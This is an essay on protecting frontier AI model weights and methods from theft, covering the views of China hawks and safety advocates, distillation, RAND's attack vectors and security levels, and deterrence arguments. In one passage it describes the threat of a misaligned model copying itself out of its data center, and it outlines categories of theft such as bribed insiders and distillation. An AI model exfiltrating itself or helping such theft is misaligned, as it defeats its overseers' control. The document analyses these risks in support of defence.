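# Securing AI model weights and lab secrets: what China hawks and AI safety advocates agree on, and what each will pay

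## What is being protected, and who wants it protected

A handful of companies known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Each holds finished models and the knowledge of how to make more, and a rival company or a foreign government could steal either. Two groups in the United States want these companies to guard both more closely. China hawks worry mainly that China will catch up with or overtake the United States in AI. Safety advocates worry mainly that AI built in any country could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because nobody controls it.

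### Model weights

The leading AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the model works through very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes so that it does better. After this process, everything the model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a bank's software, is stored in the weights.

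A model's weights are stored as a file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes, which is a lot to send over a network unnoticed but fits on a few hard drives. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. The thief can use the model without the developer's filters, account bans and monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. The stolen file does include the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but whoever holds the weights can remove them, as Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, warned in the talk *Security*.

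Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. According to figures RAND collected, training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, four of which make about three words). At that price, $78 million would pay for about 12 trillion words of output. Training costs have been rising, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a projection that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to RAND, the thief needs only two things besides the file, which are chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan of layers and connections. The structure of the file may itself reveal the architecture.

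That is enough to use the model, but competing with its owner also takes hardware, experienced staff and the next model. A few intelligence analysts can be served with little hardware, but serving a whole economy takes data centers full of chips, which China is short of. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth of the AI computing power that Google owns. The thief also lacks the people who know how the developer built the model and how to fix it when something goes wrong. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, made a similar point about the machines that print advanced chips in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). Stolen designs do not supply the decades of experience that keep such a machine running.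 Lohn also put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. If that is right, a stolen copy of the best American model would save a Chinese developer about six months, and the saving would shrink once the owner released a successor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw one large exception. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, he granted that a stolen GPT-4 would be of little use to the Chinese government without the recipe behind it. But a thief who stole a model able to do the work of AI researchers could run many copies in place of the missing staff and have them build the next model. The thief would then be limited mainly by chips. The urgency of weight security therefore depends a good deal on how near such models are.

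### Methods, outputs and published models

A rival can also learn a developer's methods without taking the model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a better network design or way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model cheaper to run and more capable. The gains compound, and between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a year's lead in methods gets nearly three times as much out of each chip.

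Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to run, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that obtained this method before its inventors described it publicly could have made all its own models far more usable. Methods are also harder to guard than weights because they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop remarked that some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on at a party. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to secure methods years before weights, arguing that the companies were already inventing what future models would depend on.

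Distillation does not require a break-in. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, and it can choose the prompts to target particular skills. According to CNAS, the developer can also extract the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning for the weaker one to imitate, and use the stronger model to remove errors from training data and grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. CNAS calls distillation adversarial when someone without authorization extracts capabilities at scale for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. The result is a partial copy. Outsiders cannot say precisely how good the copy is, and CNAS concedes that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice,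 with and without the distilled data.

Securing the weights does not stop distillation, which uses the answers that customers receive in the normal course of business. Lohn told the commission that it was also unclear whether distillation falls under the federal laws on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage.

Politicians tend to call all three routes theft, which can mislead people about what a proposal would do. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill of October 2026, aims to protect American models from foreign exploitation. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the model-protection part concerns distillation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would define such attacks with industry and publish voluntary standards for stopping them. A developer could follow those standards fully and still be vulnerable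 to a bribed employee stealing its weights.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND left these open-weight models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing, but they still limit what security can achieve for closed models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the most advanced open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by only several months. Lohn says Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in open models. Security at an American frontier developer therefore protects a lead of months over models that anyone can download for free.

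### The two camps

Yusuf Mahmood, of the conservative America First Policy Institute, is a clear example of a China hawk. In an April 2026 paper, he treats distillation, espionage, sabotage and steps toward nationalizing China's AI industry as parts of one Chinese campaign. He argues that American companies spend too little on preventing the Chinese state from stealing their models because much of the harm falls on national security and not on them, and he wants government and industry to set strong security standards together. He took his case to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on the day the paper appeared. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs that committee, extends the argument from theft to trade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, he and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee,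 urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems in November 2026 and alleged that some Chinese developers had built theirs partly by distilling American ones.

On the safety side, Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to hold off the most capable states, and it wants American developers to have the option of reaching that level within three years of her 2025 talk. Unlike Mahmood, Thiergart counts the model itself among the threats, because an AI system whose aims differ from its makers' might try to copy itself out of the data center. She therefore wants security that keeps the model in as well as keeping intruders out. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND center behind the study of weights, is concerned about theft because a stolen model could be misused.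 In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he gave the example of malicious actors using a model to develop biological weapons, a danger that does not depend on the thief's nationality.

The labels describe what a person fears most, and some people belong in both camps. Aschenbrenner, for example, feared that China would catch up with the United States through theft. He also thought that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligent systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, made nearly the same argument when introducing the bill, saying that every month without theft by China is a month gained for building safeguards. He also co-chairs the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new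 group in the House. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among its 26 founding members.

Safety advocates often borrow the hawks' vocabulary too. Thiergart speaks of recruiting for "Team USA". Covino and Delaney open *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* with the US–China rivalry, though they wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It is hard to tell from outside whether advocates use such language out of conviction or because they think policymakers in Washington will listen to it.

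### From the first RAND report to the 2026 Congress

RAND published an interim report on model weights in 2023. Nevo, one of its authors, told VentureBeat that the main concern was future models, which might plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years. He seems to have been about right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 Lohn said that the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity. RAND announced its final report on 30 May 2024 in a newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. Aschenbrenner's essay followed that year and used RAND's work as its main reference on security. In 2026 Mahmood quoted Aschenbrenner on how loosely the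 companies kept their secrets, so the hawks' case now draws on a text that is partly about safety.

On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill about distillation. The next day, the White House science office issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, welcomed it in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts this arrangement with a later House bill that would make reviews compulsory.

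Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so these controls may affect a developer's own foreign employees.

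RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) on 20 July. The same week, a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling Fable (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Bipartisan bills followed in the autumn. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced one on 29 September that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they prevent the theft of weights (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress sits in January will have to be reintroduced.

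### What agreement costs

People can oppose theft without committing to anything, but the measures that would stop a capable state take research time and money, restrict whom a company can hire, and limit what it can publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights to require isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel.

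A few people have said what they would give up for security. Aschenbrenner would rather see every American developer work at 90 percent of its speed than lose the whole lead to theft. Thiergart wants the highest level of security but rejects some of the usual means of getting there. She thinks that extreme compartmentalization, which lets employees see only the work their job requires, would reduce productivity too much, and that the industry cannot replace its many non-citizen engineers. Lohn thinks Congress should give companies energy, financing or relief from regulation only after they provide assurances that they can protect the technology. Whitesides and Harrigan ask for voluntary standards.

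The camps agree on the danger, but these positions are far apart. The strength of the coalition depends on how much of the burden of preventing theft (slower research, closed publications, narrower hiring or larger budgets) each camp has accepted itself, and how much it has assigned to others.

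## The two camps' arguments for preventing theft

Both camps want to prevent the same thefts, but they argue from different premises and so disagree about what should follow.

### The hawks' argument

The hawks reason roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will largely decide the economic and military contest between the United States and China.
2. American developers lead because they have money, chips and researchers that China cannot match.
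3. A thief who copies their weights or methods gets the result without the expense.
4. Therefore, unless the developers can keep Chinese intelligence out, American investment will arm China.

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would be the most powerful weapon America had ever built. He wrote that the companies developing it protected it no better than ordinary business software. By his estimate, export controls on Nvidia's chips cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese developers, while American AI companies were leaking methods worth about as much. He expected future methods, if kept secret, to be worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power.

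Aschenbrenner's main precedent comes from physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to be useful in making a bomb, and Leo Szilard eventually persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German program turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. Withholding a single measurement can matter a great deal, though the secrecy would have achieved little here if Bothe had measured correctly.

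Mahmood (2026) testified to the House select committee, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that model weights were in some respects a more acute weakness than trade secrets, because the Chinese military could quickly use a stolen model for surveillance and cyberattacks. He concluded that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into American AI were probably already helping Beijing.

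China may not want the models as badly as this argument assumes. Lohn told the congressional commission that American companies are trying to build AGI regardless of cost, while Chinese companies are trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough. China blocks American AI services, and by April 2026 Chinese buyers had not taken up the American chips that Washington had agreed to let them have. Lohn thinks Beijing is also wary of foreign models that carry their designers' views or hidden triggers, and it would have the same reason to distrust a stolen one. Still, he saw the motive for theft growing. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model off the open market, so China could find out what the model could do only by stealing it. The American companies also held lists of thousands of software flaws that their models had found and nobody had yet fixed.

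The most disputed question is how much of China's progress comes from taking American work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of the apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Mahmood thinks the steady gap also supports this view, because Chinese models would be unlikely to stay a constant few months behind if their developers were inventing independently. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads the Georgetown center where Lohn works, disagreed in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She considers distillation unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason that China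 keeps up, and she warned against making policy as if Chinese scientists did not innovate. Mahmood's inference is weak, since developers who learned from published papers and products on sale would also follow at a steady distance. If Toner is right, better security would lengthen the American lead by less than the hawks hope.

In his June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, and that without those leaks they would be years ahead. Two years later, their lead was six or seven months. That is consistent with both his forecast and Toner's account, and no public evidence so far favors one over the other.

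### The safety advocates' arguments

The misuse argument is the simplest. Some models can help people do mass harm, and a thief can use them without the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that stolen closed weights pose similar risks to open ones, except that the stolen weights may have none of the mitigations. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it and weaken its dangerous abilities, but a model may be stolen before that work is done. Aschenbrenner made the misuse argument about terrorists, North Korea and Iran.

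Safety advocates asked for strong protection before the hawks took up the subject seriously. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI developers might eventually have to match or exceed the information security of the best government agencies, because their attackers might include states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used a state's theft of an American developer's weights as one of its scenarios for testing the government's readiness.

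A second worry is that theft intensifies the race between developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a 2016 model of this mechanism by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, which gives its competitors a reason to cut theirs. A disaster is equally bad for every team. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

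In a two-team version of the model, a larger lead lets the leading team choose more safety and still win. Suppose that each team knows the other's ability, and that the team with the higher score, ability minus safety, wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, so it will cut its own safety to that level to win, but no further. The leader stays in front only if its lead in ability is at least *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*. The most safety it can choose and still win is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, that is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. A theft that halves the lead raises the risk to 70 percent, and a theft that removes it reduces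 the leader's safety to zero.

The model covers a single race with one winner, and a real developer could rebuild its lead afterwards. But it illustrates what safety advocates mean when they say that a developer robbed of its lead cannot risk slowing down. As an example, Aschenbrenner said a lead might allow six extra months of research on keeping AI systems under control when they begin to improve themselves. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on reducing global risks, covers the political side. The presenter wants developers to make their systems safe before building stronger ones, even if this delays them. The usual reply is that China would not wait, and anything that shrinks the American lead makes that reply more persuasive.

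Some safety advocates also want to prevent theft because it would make treaties harder to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. Many possible agreements would require monitoring every running copy of a model, which inspectors can do only if they know where the copies are. One promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a known data center and then monitor that data center closely. A stolen copy on someone else's machines would escape the monitoring, so Scher and Thiergart list weight security among the measures that governments must start early. They also point out that strong chip controls and very strong weight security might make a treaty unnecessary for a while, since Washington could then govern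 frontier AI through domestic law.

### A stolen lead in numbers

Mahmood estimated the American lead at seven months, 80,000 Hours at six and a half, and Lohn at about six. Suppose the lead is six months, both countries normally advance at the same pace, and a Chinese developer steals either the best American model on the day it is finished or a set of American methods. The table shows how this theft would affect the lead, in months, under four assumptions. Apart from the starting lead, the numbers are invented for illustration.

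| Months after the theft | No theft | Stolen model, used as it is | Stolen methods that raise the rival's pace by a quarter for one year | Stolen model that does AI research, moving the rival on at 80% of the owner's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.25 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |

If the rival starts six months behind and only uses the stolen model, the owner's lead vanishes at once. It then grows back by a month every month as the owner improves the model. After six months, the rival's own work has caught up with the stolen model, and the theft no longer makes a difference. The benefit lasts as long as the rival's original lag, so a rival that started four months behind would gain four months of use.

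Stolen methods don't help the rival immediately, because it must first train new models with them, but from about the fifth month they leave the American lead smaller than a stolen model would. The methods stop helping at the end of the year, but the rival keeps the three months it has gained, so a rival that started four months behind would then be one month behind.

These figures support the common objection that stolen weights soon become outdated, but they also show when it fails. A thief who still has access can take the next model too. If the owner finishes one every four months, the owner's lead never exceeds four months and averages two. Outdated weights can also still be misused, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so when better models exist. The objection is weakest for the theft that worried Aschenbrenner most, that of a model that can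 do AI research itself. In the table, a rival with such a model takes 30 months to fall six months behind again, even though it progresses more slowly than the owner.

The example also shows how much a theft reduces the owner's room to slow down. Suppose the owner finds a dangerous fault and stops for three months to repair it. Without a theft, it resumes work with a three-month lead. If the rival stole the model just before the pause, the owner resumes with no lead and needs another three months to build the one it would otherwise have had. A single theft of an ordinary model therefore restricts the owner for a limited time, though possibly at the worst moment, while a steady leak of methods restricts it permanently.

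The current value of the methods is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If American methods also got ten times as much out of each chip, the low end of the range Aschenbrenner predicted, the effective advantage would be 160 to 1, and theft of the methods could reduce it to 16 to 1. But China trails by only half a year with a sixteenth of the hardware, so it probably isn't far behind in methods, however it got them. The large advantage in methods that Aschenbrenner described may still be to come, or the developers may already have lost it.

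### What a protected lead is for

The two camps can agree on security while disagreeing about what the lead is for. Mahmood told the committee that he wanted offices able to carry out the president's mandate for AI dominance. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts." Safety advocates also care how many months the lead is, but they want to use some of that time. In the example above, a three-month pause for repairs shortens the US lead as much as the stolen methods do. A hawk would see little difference between the two losses, except that the pause is voluntary.

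Some people try to hold both positions. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic is known for its concern with safety, but it would profit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its position is weak evidence that the two aims are compatible. Aschenbrenner hopes that a long lead would leave time for safety, but someone with authority would have to be willing to use that time, and a government that has just spent heavily to protect its lead may be reluctant to give any of it up.

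They also differ over how far to trust the government with the secrets. Aschenbrenner thought that only the government could vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centers like military bases. He cited a security expert who believed that China could probably steal AGI weights from private companies even after a crash security program, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below ten percent. Mahmood wants the government to have a much smaller role. The Department of War would set minimum standards for every large American developer, whether or not it sells to the military, but developers would decide whether the National Security Agency (NSA) tests their defenses. He credits private competition with America's success and describes nationalization as something a struggling China might try.

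Arnold (2025), a political scientist, has written at length about the harm done by government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, he nevertheless argues that the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, should become state secrets handled by cleared staff. He fears both a Chinese monopoly and AI that nobody controls. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For the models in between, he proposes public safety evaluations, which would tell people something about the risks, and enforced secrecy for the weights and new methods.

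Toner told the Senate that companies must not use trade-secret protection as an excuse for withholding information about danger. She wants them to disclose to the public their test results, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model safe, and how much of their own research AI is already doing. Very little of this overlaps with what a thief wants, which is the weights, the training recipes and the data. The two camps come close to agreeing on whistleblowers, since Mahmood and Toner both want legal protection for employees who report problems, although Mahmood is thinking of security holes and Toner of risks to the public generally.

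The two camps differ more clearly over theft from a Chinese developer. The competition argument gives no reason to oppose it if the thief is American. The misuse argument applies in full, because a criminal group could do as much harm with a Chinese model as with an equally capable American one. Until recently the question hardly arose, since anyone could download the leading Chinese models. But in November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and that Tencent had reduced a model's hacking abilities before releasing it. Tencent presumably still holds the stronger version. The Chinese government has also proposed restricting the overseas use of models it considers world-leading.

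Outsiders might never learn of a theft from a Chinese AI company. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Chinese rules require companies to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A safety advocate who takes the misuse argument seriously should therefore want Chinese developers to have good security too, and perhaps want American experts to help them, a position few hawks would accept.

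### Racing behind closed doors

Some in the safety camp object that strong security might make developers race harder, because developers who could not see each other's work might each assume that the other was further along. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites some theoretical support for this from Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who modeled two firms that choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high. They find it harder to keep to a moderate pace if each can hide its capabilities, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down.

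Toner's distinction partly answers this, since a developer can guard how it built a model and still publish what the model can do. Publishing might remove one motive for theft, if Lohn is right that China had to steal Mythos to find out its abilities. But it would not be enough between hostile governments, because neither Beijing nor Washington has much reason to believe what the other country's companies report about their own tests. Spies may also learn from published results which model is worth stealing.

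A related complaint is about how the effort looks from abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and set off an arms race. Securing a data center doesn't threaten anyone by itself, but Chinese officials would see it alongside the export controls and the talk of dominance, and might reasonably conclude that Washington was preparing something it wanted to keep from them.

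Strong security would also concentrate power. If nobody can copy the most capable model, the company or president who controls it has no equal. Toner told the Senate that private companies were already developing strategically important systems with little visibility for Congress or the executive branch. Stronger security would make that problem worse unless someone outside the company had a right to inspect its work. Even so, letting China steal the model would be a bad way to limit American power.

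### Sabotage as a source of stability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a deeper objection to the strongest forms of security. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could dominate every other country. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, so they would rather disable the project before it succeeded. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says the three have in mind cyberattacks on data centers and even physical strikes on the computing and energy facilities behind them. If every country expects such sabotage, none can safely rush to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual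 Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The arrangement requires each side to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. They think security strong enough to stop a superpower is unrealistic and likely to provoke one. They also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and think China does too. Their view therefore favors good security short of the top level, which the SL5 Task Force is trying to make available. Hendrycks had earlier co-written *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which warns that developers might have to match the best agencies, so safety advocates have not settled the question among themselves.

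Preventing theft interferes mainly with covert sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why AI projects are vulnerable. Data centers are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, chip supply chains are fragile, and security at most developers is lax enough for well-resourced countries to get at their information. Better protection for weights would change only the last of these, so a missile could still hit the data center. But the access that lets spies copy a model also lets them see how far the project has progressed and damage it quietly. If developers shut them out, their government knows less and has fewer mild options, so bombing makes up a larger share of the options that remain.

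Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals and stealing their best models. On this view, some leakage helps prevent war. That is uncomfortable to defend, and it directly conflicts with the misuse argument, since Aschenbrenner lists Russia among the thieves to fear.

Critics have raised several objections to the theory. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney and Peter Wildeford object that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. David Abecassis objected that automated research might move too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Others,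 including Arnold, have pointed out that countries would have to judge each other's progress from poor intelligence and might attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence rather than to their proposal.

These replies rest on little evidence, because nobody has yet tried to deter an AI project this way. Under the theory, though, the order of events matters. If developers reach the highest level of security before rivals have another way to see what they are doing, the result could be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an "opaque, heavily hardened race." Inspections like those Scher and Thiergart describe could replace spying as a way to reassure rivals, and they work better when the weights stay where inspectors can watch them. But most of the methods need years of development, and both governments would have to let the inspectors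 in.

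## Engineering studies of how weights could be stolen and defended

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual starting point for the engineering question of whether developers could stop a superpower from stealing their models. It lists the ways to steal a model and the defenses needed against each kind of attacker.

### How RAND listed the attacks

RAND (2024) drew on published accounts of past attacks and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies. The others came from government, the security industry and insider-threat research. RAND listed an attack if it found evidence that someone had used the attack successfully on a real system, if several experts vouched for undisclosed cases, or if most of those who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

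The list has 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four involve hard-to-reach networks and signals (such as the faint radio emissions of a working computer), physical entry, suppliers, and people, whom an attacker can bribe, blackmail or place in the company as new hires.

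A thief may need only one of these. Spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its model to a bribed engineer. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, though a fix had been available for more than two years.

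The researchers then sorted attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on their staff, time and money. OC4 covers routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations those countries care about most. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and malicious employees. The employees have much less money and skill than the syndicates, but they are already inside, and RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

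The experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises that upper limit by 20 percentage points. No attack scores above 3 for an amateur. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 of the 38 attacks, including all five that work through people. For instance, placing an agent among the new hires scores 1 for a crime syndicate, 3 for a routine state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

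### What the scores measure

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if much remained to be done, so these figures are not the odds that China will steal a model. RAND also assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the most basic protection, so the scores do not apply to a developer with stronger security. The scores reflect both what attackers can do and what they are willing to do. Military takeover scores only 2 for the most capable states, presumably because few would start a war to steal model weights.

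A score can be far from the chance of a theft, as two hypothetical examples show. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the whole operation has a 51 percent chance. If one successful attack is enough and each attempt has a 10 percent chance, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody can turn the table of scores into a probability of theft without knowing the steps, the number of attempts and the actual defenses.

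The scores are also rough expert judgments. Most experts commented on a minority of the attacks, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on the estimates they disputed. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. Each published score is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of their opinions. The experts tended to agree about what amateurs and criminals can do, but disagreed about the state operations that worry both camps most. RAND's counts of the attacks open to states but not to lesser attackers also differ slightly, with about a dozen in one place, eight in another, and nine in the table of scores.

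RAND has good reason to suspect that the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. But that secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the high scores.

Some of the scores are probably out of date. Distillation got a 2 for routine state operations and a 3 for top-priority ones, but two years later American agencies were accusing Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The difference is partly one of definition, because a distilled model is a partial copy and the experts were scoring steps toward the weights. Still, RAND had warned that AI-specific attacks could change very rapidly. Criminals' score of 2 for having a large stock of undiscovered software flaws may also be out of date, now that AI models find such flaws by the thousand.

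The list of attacks is more useful than the scores because a developer can check its defenses against the list and find gaps. If hundreds of employees can copy the weights to a laptop, that is a vulnerability whether a bribe has a 30 or 90 percent chance of working.

### The five security levels

RAND matched the attackers with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it guards against, so defenses against planted employees start at SL4. An error of one point in a score could move an expensive measure up or down a level, although the researchers also adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts.

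| Level | Attacker it should stop | Characteristic measures | RAND's view of feasibility and time in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password; commercial security products; basic staff training | Comes largely with modern platforms and cloud services; stops only trivial attacks |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; guarded data centers; outside security reviews | Current best practice, applied everywhere; does not address insiders |
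| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a malicious employee | Few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security | No date for the whole level, but most of the urgent steps, many of them at this level, would take about a year |
| SL4 | A routine state operation: 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four independent layers | No date; much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and perhaps different data centers |
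| SL5 | A top-priority state operation: 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources; eight independent layers | Not possible in 2024; critical measures might take five years and would probably need help from national security agencies |

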